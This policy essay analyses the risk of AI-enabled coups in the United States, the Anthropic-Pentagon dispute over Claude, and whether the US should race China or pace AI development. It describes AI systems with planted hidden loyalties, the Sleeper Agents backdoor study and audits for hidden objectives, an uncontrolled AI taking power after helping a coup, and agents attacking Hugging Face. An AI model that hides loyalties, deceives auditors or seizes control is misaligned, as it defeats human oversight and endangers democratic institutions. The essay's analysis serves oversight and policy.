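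The most severe form of this danger is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using AI in place of the human support a coup once needed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this risk at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They focus on AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Current models are already strong at hacking, but nobody has such robots.

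### Who would hold the advantage

An American advantage could belong to the president and the executive branch, to the head of an AI company, or to a public body that answers to Congress and the courts.

The president commands the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and federal prosecutors, so many of the people who would use the AI already take the president's orders. But private companies own the models and most of the data centres. A president also faces elections, term limits, a Congress that controls spending and judges who can block orders. A president who wanted to escape these checks might be able to remove them one at a time while staying within the political system, without a sudden coup. Political scientists call this backsliding.

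The head of an AI company has the models and the people who understand them, but no army and no legal authority over the public. A board of directors can legally dismiss a chief executive, and OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 for not being candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The staff had more power than the board in that dispute, but a company's staff would lose much of their power to keep or remove a chief executive if AI did most of its research. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him.

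Congress set a precedent for putting a powerful technology under a public body in 1946, when it took the atomic bomb programme away from the army and gave it to a commission of five civilians. The president appointed them, the Senate confirmed them, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw them. But the president kept the decision to use the bombs, and can still order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. A similar commission for AI would therefore have to control how the government used its systems as well as how it built them. It would also need protection from the president. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two boards while they challenged their removal in court, although Congress had meant the boards to be independent.

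The president currently has force and legal authority but depends on the companies for models, while the companies depend on the government for permission and protection. This mutual dependence is an accidental check on both. It would disappear if the government took over the leading company, or if a president and a chief executive decided to work together.

### Three ways AI could replace supporters

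Forethought identifies three risk factors for AI-enabled coups, and the most visible is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A ministry, army or company might replace its staff with AI that puts the leader's instructions first. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want this, such as speed and fewer leaks, even if they have no thought of seizing power. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, the head of state argues that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and their designers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority. Military AI today follows instructions, while its human operators judge whether an order is legal, so an army that removed the operators would also remove that judgement.

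Such an army would not have to be fully automated. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that some needed only a few battalions, provided the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

The second risk factor is a hidden loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve the institution that uses it while secretly serving someone else. The head of the company that builds the system is best placed to arrange this. Once AI builds new AI, a compromised system could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the armed forces might end up using a later generation without anyone outside the company knowing about the loyalty.

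In a 2024 experiment called "Sleeper Agents", Anthropic researchers trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and code with deliberate flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But the trigger was simple and the researchers had planted it openly. A hidden loyalty that took effect only at the right political moment would be much harder to create, and Forethought thinks that nobody could currently insert one into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. Cruder tampering has already happened. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users noticed within hours, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

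The third is exclusive access to powerful systems. If many groups had equally good AI, they could watch and resist each other. Forethought expects access to narrow because rising costs and self-reinforcing progress may leave fewer companies at the frontier, and because each company will restrict its most dangerous systems to a few people. Companies already keep some finished models to themselves for months. A chief executive could demand an unrestricted version for productivity, or a president could for national security.

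These factors also reinforce each other. A company head whose AI researchers obeyed every instruction could order them to plant hidden loyalties. If that company's AI was far ahead, outside auditors would have only weaker tools for finding those loyalties.

Would-be rulers would also have to trust their own AI. Forethought warns that an AI its makers had failed to control might help with the coup and then take power for itself. That risk might deter a careful plotter, but perhaps not one who thought the AI was loyal.

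### How a race could make a coup easier

Katzke and Futerman argue that advocates of racing have overlooked a domestic danger that follows from their own assumption. If the United States could use superintelligence to overpower China, then the company, project leader or government agency that controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

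A decisive advantage over China is not quite enough to show that American democracy would be in danger. The American army could already overpower every other American institution, but it has never tried, largely because soldiers and officers would refuse. Some of the tools for dominating China, such as interceptors in orbit, would also be of little use against domestic institutions such as courts. The argument also depends on superintelligence replacing or controlling the people who would now refuse, which is likely if it is as capable as advocates of racing expect.

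Katzke and Futerman also argue that a country racing to build superintelligence would have to work quickly and in secret, with no input from the public. Designing a superintelligence that answered to democratic institutions, if it is possible, would involve law, ethics and political philosophy, and a race would leave little time for any of them. If it is impossible, the best remaining outcome would be an enlightened despot. They conclude that racing would undermine the authority the United States claims for racing, which rests on acting for a free people.

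Secrecy most helps someone who wants to build hidden loyalties into AI systems, because fewer people see how each system is made. A project can have good reasons for secrecy, since China might otherwise steal its models. But protecting models from foreign spies usually relies on trusting a small group at the top, and safeguards against a coup have to work even if someone in that group is plotting it.

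A single national project would make access as exclusive as possible. The race gives the government a practical reason to create one, because American companies do not pool their chips, and doing so would be the quickest way to use the whole national advantage in compute. Pooling them would also leave the project without a domestic rival. Centralisation would stop American companies from cutting corners on safety to beat each other, but Forethought recommends avoiding it unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

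A president could use emergency powers to put loyal AI to work before anyone had debated it. Congress can pass a resolution to end a national emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019, Trump vetoed a resolution to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him. In a tense race with China, fewer members of Congress might try to end an emergency.

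Fear of falling behind also discourages regulation. When Forethought published its paper, no American law required companies to disclose what their unreleased models could do. California has since begun to require large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it was not written to find hidden loyalties. The armed forces are under pressure to deploy AI quickly, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has endorsed doing so. A rushed programme would probably reuse the same software in many weapons, so a single flaw or hidden loyalty could affect most of them.

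The Cold War suggests that rivalry can damage a democracy without ending it. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a secret programme to disrupt domestic political groups, including civil rights organisations, at first in the name of fighting communism. The FBI ended it after burglars took files from one of its offices and sent them to newspapers. Congress then investigated and strengthened its oversight. American institutions corrected the abuse, but it took 15 years and depended on paper files, journalists and officials willing to talk.

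### The dispute over what the Pentagon may do with Claude

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best recent evidence of how the government and a leading AI company behave when they disagree about control. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to drop these limits, and it refused the day before, according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

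Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors were to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Days earlier, Hegseth had instead proposed making Anthropic supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

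The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that if a company can decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, its unelected chief executive has a veto over an elected government. Anthropic argues that the law does not yet protect people from what AI can do. For example, federal agencies can buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such records into profiles of almost everyone. The rule that people must exercise judgement over the use of force is the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite.

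Two federal courts reached different results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, about three weeks after the formal designation, and blocked them permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She also found that Anthropic had no secret access to the models it had installed in national security systems.

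On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might build restrictions into Claude that stopped it from doing authorised work.

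Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and the second covers the risk that "any person" will, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin thought the government was retaliating for public criticism, while the majority in Washington thought the order it reviewed resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

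The case was still open in early December. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

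Nobody in this dispute was trying to seize power, and the courts protected Anthropic from the broader penalties. But the D.C. Circuit's ruling, if it stands, makes it riskier for companies to refuse the government. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) notes that the government may now be able to use this power against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its plans. That could include a company that trained its AI to refuse unconstitutional orders.

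### Who watches the White House and the companies

Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He may have meant this only as a slogan, but as a rule for governing AI it would do nothing about the risk of a coup by the president, because it would rely entirely on the person the other checks exist to restrain.

The administration has since kept oversight within the executive branch and the companies. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so a company could drop these measures if they became inconvenient. Still, an auditor with real access could make it harder to plant a hidden loyalty.

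On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates federal work on AI. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the office that manages federal employees. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). White House task forces usually work this way, and nothing suggests that this one controls any company's models. Its charter gives it 120 days to report on subjects including civil liberties, according to The White Rabbit Report's *The Task Force Is Real* (2026). But if a crisis did lead the government to take over frontier AI, this group would be the obvious choice to run it, and none of its members answers mainly to Congress or the courts.

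On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters and to work with Clayton's group (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). According to the White Rabbit Report, the department's memo also gives the task force the work of an earlier unit set up to challenge state AI laws.

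The heads of the leading companies have warned about concentrated power. In his 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that superintelligence should be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, but also lists AI companies, including his own, and democracies with advanced AI. He notes that the companies lack a state's legitimacy but control data centres, have expert knowledge and reach millions of users every day. These warnings are credible partly because they are awkward for the people making them. They don't bind either man, and both companies are still trying to build the technology.

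### What stands in the way of a seizure

Mature democracies rarely have coups, and the United States has more obstacles to one than most. It divides power among 50 states, three branches of the federal government, and several armed services and competing AI laboratories. Each obstacle would be weaker the more it relies on people whom AI could replace.

Voters were still able to change control of Congress in November 2026. Democrats won both chambers, taking at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). From January 2027 they will be able to issue subpoenas and call executives to testify. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave,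 New AI Rules?*. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports an NBC News exit poll in which 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

Congress can investigate more easily than it can legislate, because Trump can veto any bill, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Elections are also slow. If AI capabilities doubled every four months, they would grow 64-fold in the two years between congressional elections. A group that gained a large advantage in that time might use it to win the next election with better strategy and propaganda, or to ignore the result.

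The states run those elections and have their own police forces and National Guard units. In December 2025 the Supreme Court left in place an order that stopped Trump from deploying the Guard in Illinois over its governor's objection. States also regulate AI, and the new Congress is unlikely to override them, according to National Law Review. But a state's police could do little against an automated federal force unless the state had comparable AI, which it would have to get from the same few companies.

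Courts rely on marshals who work for the Justice Department to enforce their orders, so a ruling against the president takes effect only if officials obey it. They mostly do, because many of them believe in the law and any of them may later face prosecution or disgrace. Replacing these officials with obedient AI would remove this check on the president.

The military is now the hardest obstacle for a plotter, and the one that automation would weaken most. In June 2020, when Trump was threatening to send active-duty troops against protesters, Defense Secretary Mark Esper publicly opposed using them, and Trump did not send them. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, and a plotter would have to persuade or evade thousands of them across separate services. If most combat units were machines under a single command system, the plotter would need to control only that system.

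Rival laboratories could still be a check after the government had automated much of its work, because they depend less on people inside it. The reasons for doubting that a lead over China will last apply even more strongly to a lead over an American competitor. Researchers move between companies in the same city, and California, where most of the leading laboratories are, does not let employers ban staff from joining a rival. So one company would probably struggle to stay far ahead unless AI was rapidly speeding up AI research or the government had merged the laboratories. But rivals would be a check only if they resisted, and a president could win over several companies with contracts or threaten them with the kind of penalties Anthropic faced.

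A company's chief executive acting alone would still need electricity from the public grid to run data centres, and police could arrest the executive. Forethought imagines a company overcoming this by growing rich enough to build a vast robot industry, then quickly converting it to make weapons. That would be hard to hide, and the government would have time to act if it understood what was happening. Taking power through the presidency would require fewer new inventions, since the president already commands the forces that would carry out the orders.

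### Whether safeguards would hold

Forethought argues that AI should obey the law rather than any one person, and that this rule should be in place before AI can meaningfully assist a coup. The rule would have stopped the robots in the scenario above, but laws are often unclear when power is at stake. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that interrogation methods such as waterboarding were legal, and the department withdrew their main memo two years later. An AI that followed the law would have had to decide whether to rely on the memo. If it always followed the government lawyers' advice, a president could get around the rule by choosing the lawyers. If it never did, it would be deciding for itself what was legal, which few officials would accept in a weapon.

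A narrower rule would be easier to apply. Using troops to stop Congress from meeting, or to keep a president in office after the term has ended, is a sign of a coup under almost any reading of the Constitution. Developers could train military AI to refuse such acts and to require approval from several officials, and perhaps a judge, for any use of force at home. This would do less to prevent backsliding, in which each step may be legal, so Forethought also wants rules against using government AI for partisan purposes.

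Audits are the main protection against hidden loyalties. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth could question the model but did not have its weights or training data. The experiment suggests that audits can work but may depend on full access. However, the model was not a superintelligence helping its makers deceive the auditors. Forethought recommends that auditors also see the code, its change history and the logs of how staff used AI. If a company refuses to give outsiders this access, its own employees could run the deeper checks, though they work for the person most likely to have planted the loyalty.

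Shared access would reduce the advantage of whoever reached the frontier first. Companies could give Congress, the courts and independent auditors models as good as those their executives and the White House use. A Senate committee with such a model could examine a proposed weapons programme without relying on the Pentagon's explanation. Some capabilities are too dangerous to share widely, because more users mean more chances for theft or for an attack on infrastructure such as a power grid. Forethought suggests sharing general reasoning and strategic advice as widely as possible while closely supervising advanced hacking and weapons design. That is sensible, although good strategic advice would also help someone carefully plotting to seize power.

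The last proposal is to buy military AI from several independent companies. Suppose each supplier has a 5 per cent chance of having planted a hidden loyalty, and these risks are independent. With one supplier, that is the chance that somebody secretly controls the whole force. With three, the chance that all are compromised is only one in 8,000, and the loyalties would probably be to different people. But the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 14 per cent, and control of a third of the force might be enough for a coup, since some past coups needed only a few battalions. Using several suppliers therefore helps most if the other two-thirds can quickly detect and stop the compromised third. It helps much less if all three companies used the same AI to write their software.

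A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that a government cannot unilaterally change the terms on which a company sells it AI. The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens that reply, because the government can now exclude a supplier whose terms it dislikes and buy from a more accommodating one. The paper argues more convincingly that removing a safeguard draws attention and gives opponents time to organise, and that many people who would take power if it came easily would not work for years to get it.

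It also argues that everyone has a reason to support such rules now, since nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. This reason will weaken as one company or branch of government pulls ahead, because its leaders will know that the rules restrain them more than anyone else.

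## Comparing a Chinese win, an American win and no winner

Leaders whom voters cannot remove would control a Chinese decisive advantage from the start, while an American one could end up under the control of a few people no longer accountable to voters. A government deciding whether to race can only change the chances that China wins, that the United States wins or that nobody does. Someone mainly worried about concentrated power should want the policy that makes it least likely overall, which may not be the one that gives the best chance of winning to the country they prefer.

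### Racing to keep the advantage from someone worse

The best argument for racing is that AI will give some country a decisive advantage whatever governments do, so the only open question is which one. Dominance would be dangerous in anyone's hands, on this view, but the United States at least starts with elections and independent courts. American officials rarely make the whole argument, but they share its conclusion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States "must stay ahead" of China in AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026).

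The argument for racing works if either the United States or China is certain to win. Each percentage point that the United States adds to its chance of winning then lowers China's by the same amount, so racing makes concentrated power less likely as long as an American victory is less likely than a Chinese one to lead to it. That could be true even if American democracy were in very poor health.

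Opponents of racing reply that it also raises the chance that anyone wins decisively. A race puts more money and chips into the most dangerous capabilities and gives other countries less time to adapt to each advance. It may also help the rival, because Chinese labs copy American advances. If the two countries would otherwise have stayed roughly balanced, an American attempt to prevent Chinese dominance could make dominance possible.

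### An example with invented numbers

The table uses made-up numbers to show how the reply works. In it, Chinese dominance has a 90 per cent chance of ending in concentrated power, and American dominance has a 30 per cent chance.

| | Racing | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that China dominates | 5% | 8% |
| Chance that the US dominates | 25% | 5% |
| Chance that nobody dominates | 70% | 87% |
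| Concentrated power through China | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Concentrated power through the US | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| Total chance of concentrated power | 12% | 8.7% |

Racing makes an American win, the safer of the two, five times as likely and a Chinese win less likely. But it also makes concentrated power more likely overall, because most of the added American wins come from cases where nobody would have won otherwise.

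In general, racing is worse if

added chance of American dominance × its risk > avoided chance of Chinese dominance × its risk,

where "its risk" is the chance that this country's dominance ends in concentrated power. Here the left side is 20 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points, and the right side is 3 × 0.9, or 2.7 points. The difference of 3.3 points is the gap between the two totals.

The result reverses under other assumptions. If American dominance ended badly only 10 per cent of the time, racing would give a total of 7 per cent and restraint 7.7 per cent. The two options are equal when that figure is 13.5 per cent. Racing would also be better if restraint raised China's chance to 15 per cent instead of 8, since the total under restraint would then be 15 per cent. So two people who agree about how dangerous each winner would be can still disagree about racing if they differ on how much an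 American slowdown would help China.

The totals also count all concentrated power as equally bad. Someone might think that rule by the Chinese Communist Party would be worse than rule by an American clique, perhaps because the party has more experience with repression. In this example, racing becomes the better policy if Chinese rule is more than about 2.2 times as bad. If it is three times as bad, racing scores 21 and restraint 23.1, where lower is better and each point is equivalent to a one per cent chance of rule by an American clique. Restraint does better if, as republican theorists would argue, being at another country's mercy is already a form of domination. Every decisive advantage then concentrates power, and the totals become 30 per cent for racing and 13 per cent for restraint.

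The table leaves out war and loss of control, which can decide a close comparison. Suppose again that a Chinese outcome is three times as bad as an American one, which puts racing ahead by 2.1 points. Even if extinction were only as bad as the Chinese outcome, racing would lose that lead if it raised the chance of extinction by 0.7 percentage points. These risks matter even more to people who doubt that AI can overcome a nuclear deterrent. Those people would lower all four chances of dominance, perhaps to a tenth of the table's values, and the two policies would then differ by only a third of a point on concentrated power.

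### A lead for defence only

The table compares only two policies, but a country could also try to stay ahead without seeking to dominate anyone. Bessent describes the American lead this way, calling the country's AI companies "our shield" against foreign AI and saying they protect the United States best by staying at the frontier. For example, if a new Chinese model can break into power stations, an American lab that reached the same ability months earlier has had time to help secure them.

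A large supply of chips could serve the same purpose even if the models were equally good. Parrack suggests that the United States could run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. If China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research, the United States, with nine units, could match that research and have 8.5 units left, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. This assumes that the United States does the research only once. If three competing labs each used half a unit to match China's research, the ratio would fall to 15.

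Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, described a similarly limited aim in early December. He said Washington insists on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific but does not seek to strangle China or change its regime, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). He was speaking about strategy in general, not AI.

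The main weakness of a defensive lead is that China cannot confirm it is defensive. A model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them can usually find flaws in Chinese software too. Even if Beijing believed Colby, a later administration could use what this one had built. Nobody knows how large a lead would bring dominance, so a government that tried to stop just short of dominance could reach it by mistake.

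### Pacing the frontier

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) made it a central question for the industry. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

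Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn far more from today's models than they could from those of 2023, when people first called for a pause. His plan has three steps:

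1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can inspect training as well as finished models. Banks already work alongside resident supervisors in some countries. Anthropic has committed to this step on its own.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult and needs government support.
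3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Parrack notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk have also called for pacing. A company near the front has a commercial interest in an agreement that slows its competitors, but the first step requires Anthropic to give up some secrecy whatever its rivals do.

Trump has rejected the international part of this. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI," he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi sounds friendlier to regulation and has called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. But a country can adopt all of these without slowing down, and a government that is behind has little reason to accept a pace that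 keeps it behind.

The voluntary accord that six American companies signed in September covers a small part of Amodei's first step. On 3 December the companies set dates for its main provisions, with auditors due by the end of the year and a board review planned by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI. Some members of Congress want much more, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

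Two analyses conclude that the United States could slow down without China's agreement and remain competitive. Parrack considers a cap on the compute that labs use for research, while they continue to sell and deploy AI as before. He argues that this might reduce overall speed only slightly, because accidents also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A slower pace would also give labs time to protect their models from theft. Parrack thinks that the American advantage in compute is large enough to match China's research speed, or even to use twice as much compute for research as China does, with plenty left for safety and security.

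ChinaTalk considers two versions of a slowdown. Limits on compute, or on the use of AI to automate research, would erase a sizable part of the American lead but probably not all of it. If labs instead kept building at full speed but waited longer to release each model, the true gap might stay the same or even grow. Suppose copying moves Chinese labs forward by about six months. If American labs delayed releases by an extra six months, Chinese labs would have roughly six months' less progress to learn from.

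Stricter limits on compute would take away more of the American lead. On the Institute for Progress's figures, each halving of the compute that American labs use for research would shorten their lead by a little over three months. One halving would therefore remove almost half of the observed gap of about seven months, and two would remove nearly all of it, unless Chinese labs also slowed down for lack of new American models to copy. These figures suggest that American labs could slow down moderately and stay ahead. If they slowed down severely, keeping the lead would depend on export controls and better security, both of which could fail.

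Delaying releases could also make a coup easier, because a few people inside each company would have longer with models that nobody else can use. Having evaluators inside the companies and giving Congress and the courts access during the delay would help reduce this risk.

Even if the United States manages a slowdown well and keeps its lead, it could speed up again and reach the same decisive advantage a year or two later. The delay would make concentrated power less likely only if Americans used the time to build stronger checks at home, or if the two countries used it to reach an agreement.

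### A verified agreement

An agreement could limit what both countries build and let each inspect the other. It would address the trust dilemma directly and reduce the pressure for secrecy at home.

An agreement's main weakness is that one side may cheat. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a working agreement cuts each country's chance of dominance to 2 per cent. With the same risks as before, the chance of concentrated power is 2.4 per cent, far lower than under either racing or unilateral restraint. Suppose also that secretly breaking the agreement would raise China's chance of dominance to 30 per cent and leave America's at 2. The chance of concentrated power would then be 27.6 per cent. In this example, the agreement is better than unilateral restraint only if the chance of undetected cheating is below 25 per cent, and better than racing only if that chance is below about 38 per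 cent.

Inspectors may keep the chance of cheating that low as long as superintelligence requires enormous data centres, but probably not if a country can hide the work in ordinary commercial research. An agreement would also need someone to enforce it, and an agency strong enough to shut down any AI project in the world would need checks on its power. Countries other than the United States and China have a stake in how those checks work. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that the lack of global governance of AI posed an "enormous risk".

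### The US–China dialogue so far

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have not negotiated limits on it. China's commerce ministry said they held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents, and the talks left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails in the same week.

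During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up the incident channel. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and also gives November for the next round.

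In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue to begin") that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. By early December it was still unclear whether it had taken place.

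Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry said the countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but did not mention any limit on military systems.

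The understanding is broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because neither Trump nor Xi has said whether a commander must approve each strike or could approve a whole operation and let AI choose the targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

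On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The plan seems to conflict with his promise a day earlier to oppose anything that would control or stifle AI, though he may mean rules that bind only the two countries and that he can abandon. The leaders have another chance to agree on details in mid-December, when Trump expects Xi at the G20 summit in Miami.

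The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. An agent that broke into computers in the other country would probably qualify, but one government could warn the other only after the company knew that its agents were responsible.

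Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests that the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to freeze the race at this point. The two governments have not begun to negotiate a verified limit on frontier AI, which, unlike an alert channel, would require them to give up something important.

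### A balance in which neither can dominate

The two countries could also try to prevent either from dominating the other, even while they compete. Each could protect its own nuclear deterrent and avoid weapons that seem designed to disarm its rival. Neither step needs a treaty, and a country can take both without knowing how good its rival's AI is. Some diplomacy has similar aims. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in November to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, and American and Chinese officers have been meeting to prevent accidents at sea.

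A deliberate balance would require restraint from whichever country was ahead. If the United States gained an AI that could find every Chinese submarine, it would have to let China find new ways to hide them. Such restraint would contradict almost everything American officials now say about the contest. Colby wants a balance of power that favours the United States, and Chinese leaders presumably want one that favours China. They cannot both succeed, and each may see the other's attempt to restore the balance as an attempt to overturn it. An intelligence explosion could also upset the balance before either government noticed.

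A balance of power protects countries from each other, but it does much less to protect people from their own governments, which could still use AI to repress them. The table's totals leave this out, because they count concentrated power only when one country dominates the others. Suppose permanent tyranny within the great powers were just as bad as that. Restraint makes a world without a winner more likely, so it would lose its advantage if such a world had more than about a 19 per cent chance of ending in that tyranny.

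Tyranny would probably be less bad in a divided world than in one with a single winner, because some external checks would survive. A balance of power would also keep the American and Chinese governments dependent on allies and trading partners, who could object if either began to replace its soldiers and officials with obedient AI. But foreign pressure has rarely been enough to bring down a determined dictatorship, so even with a stable balance, each country's courts, legislatures, companies and soldiers would have to prevent an AI-enabled coup themselves.
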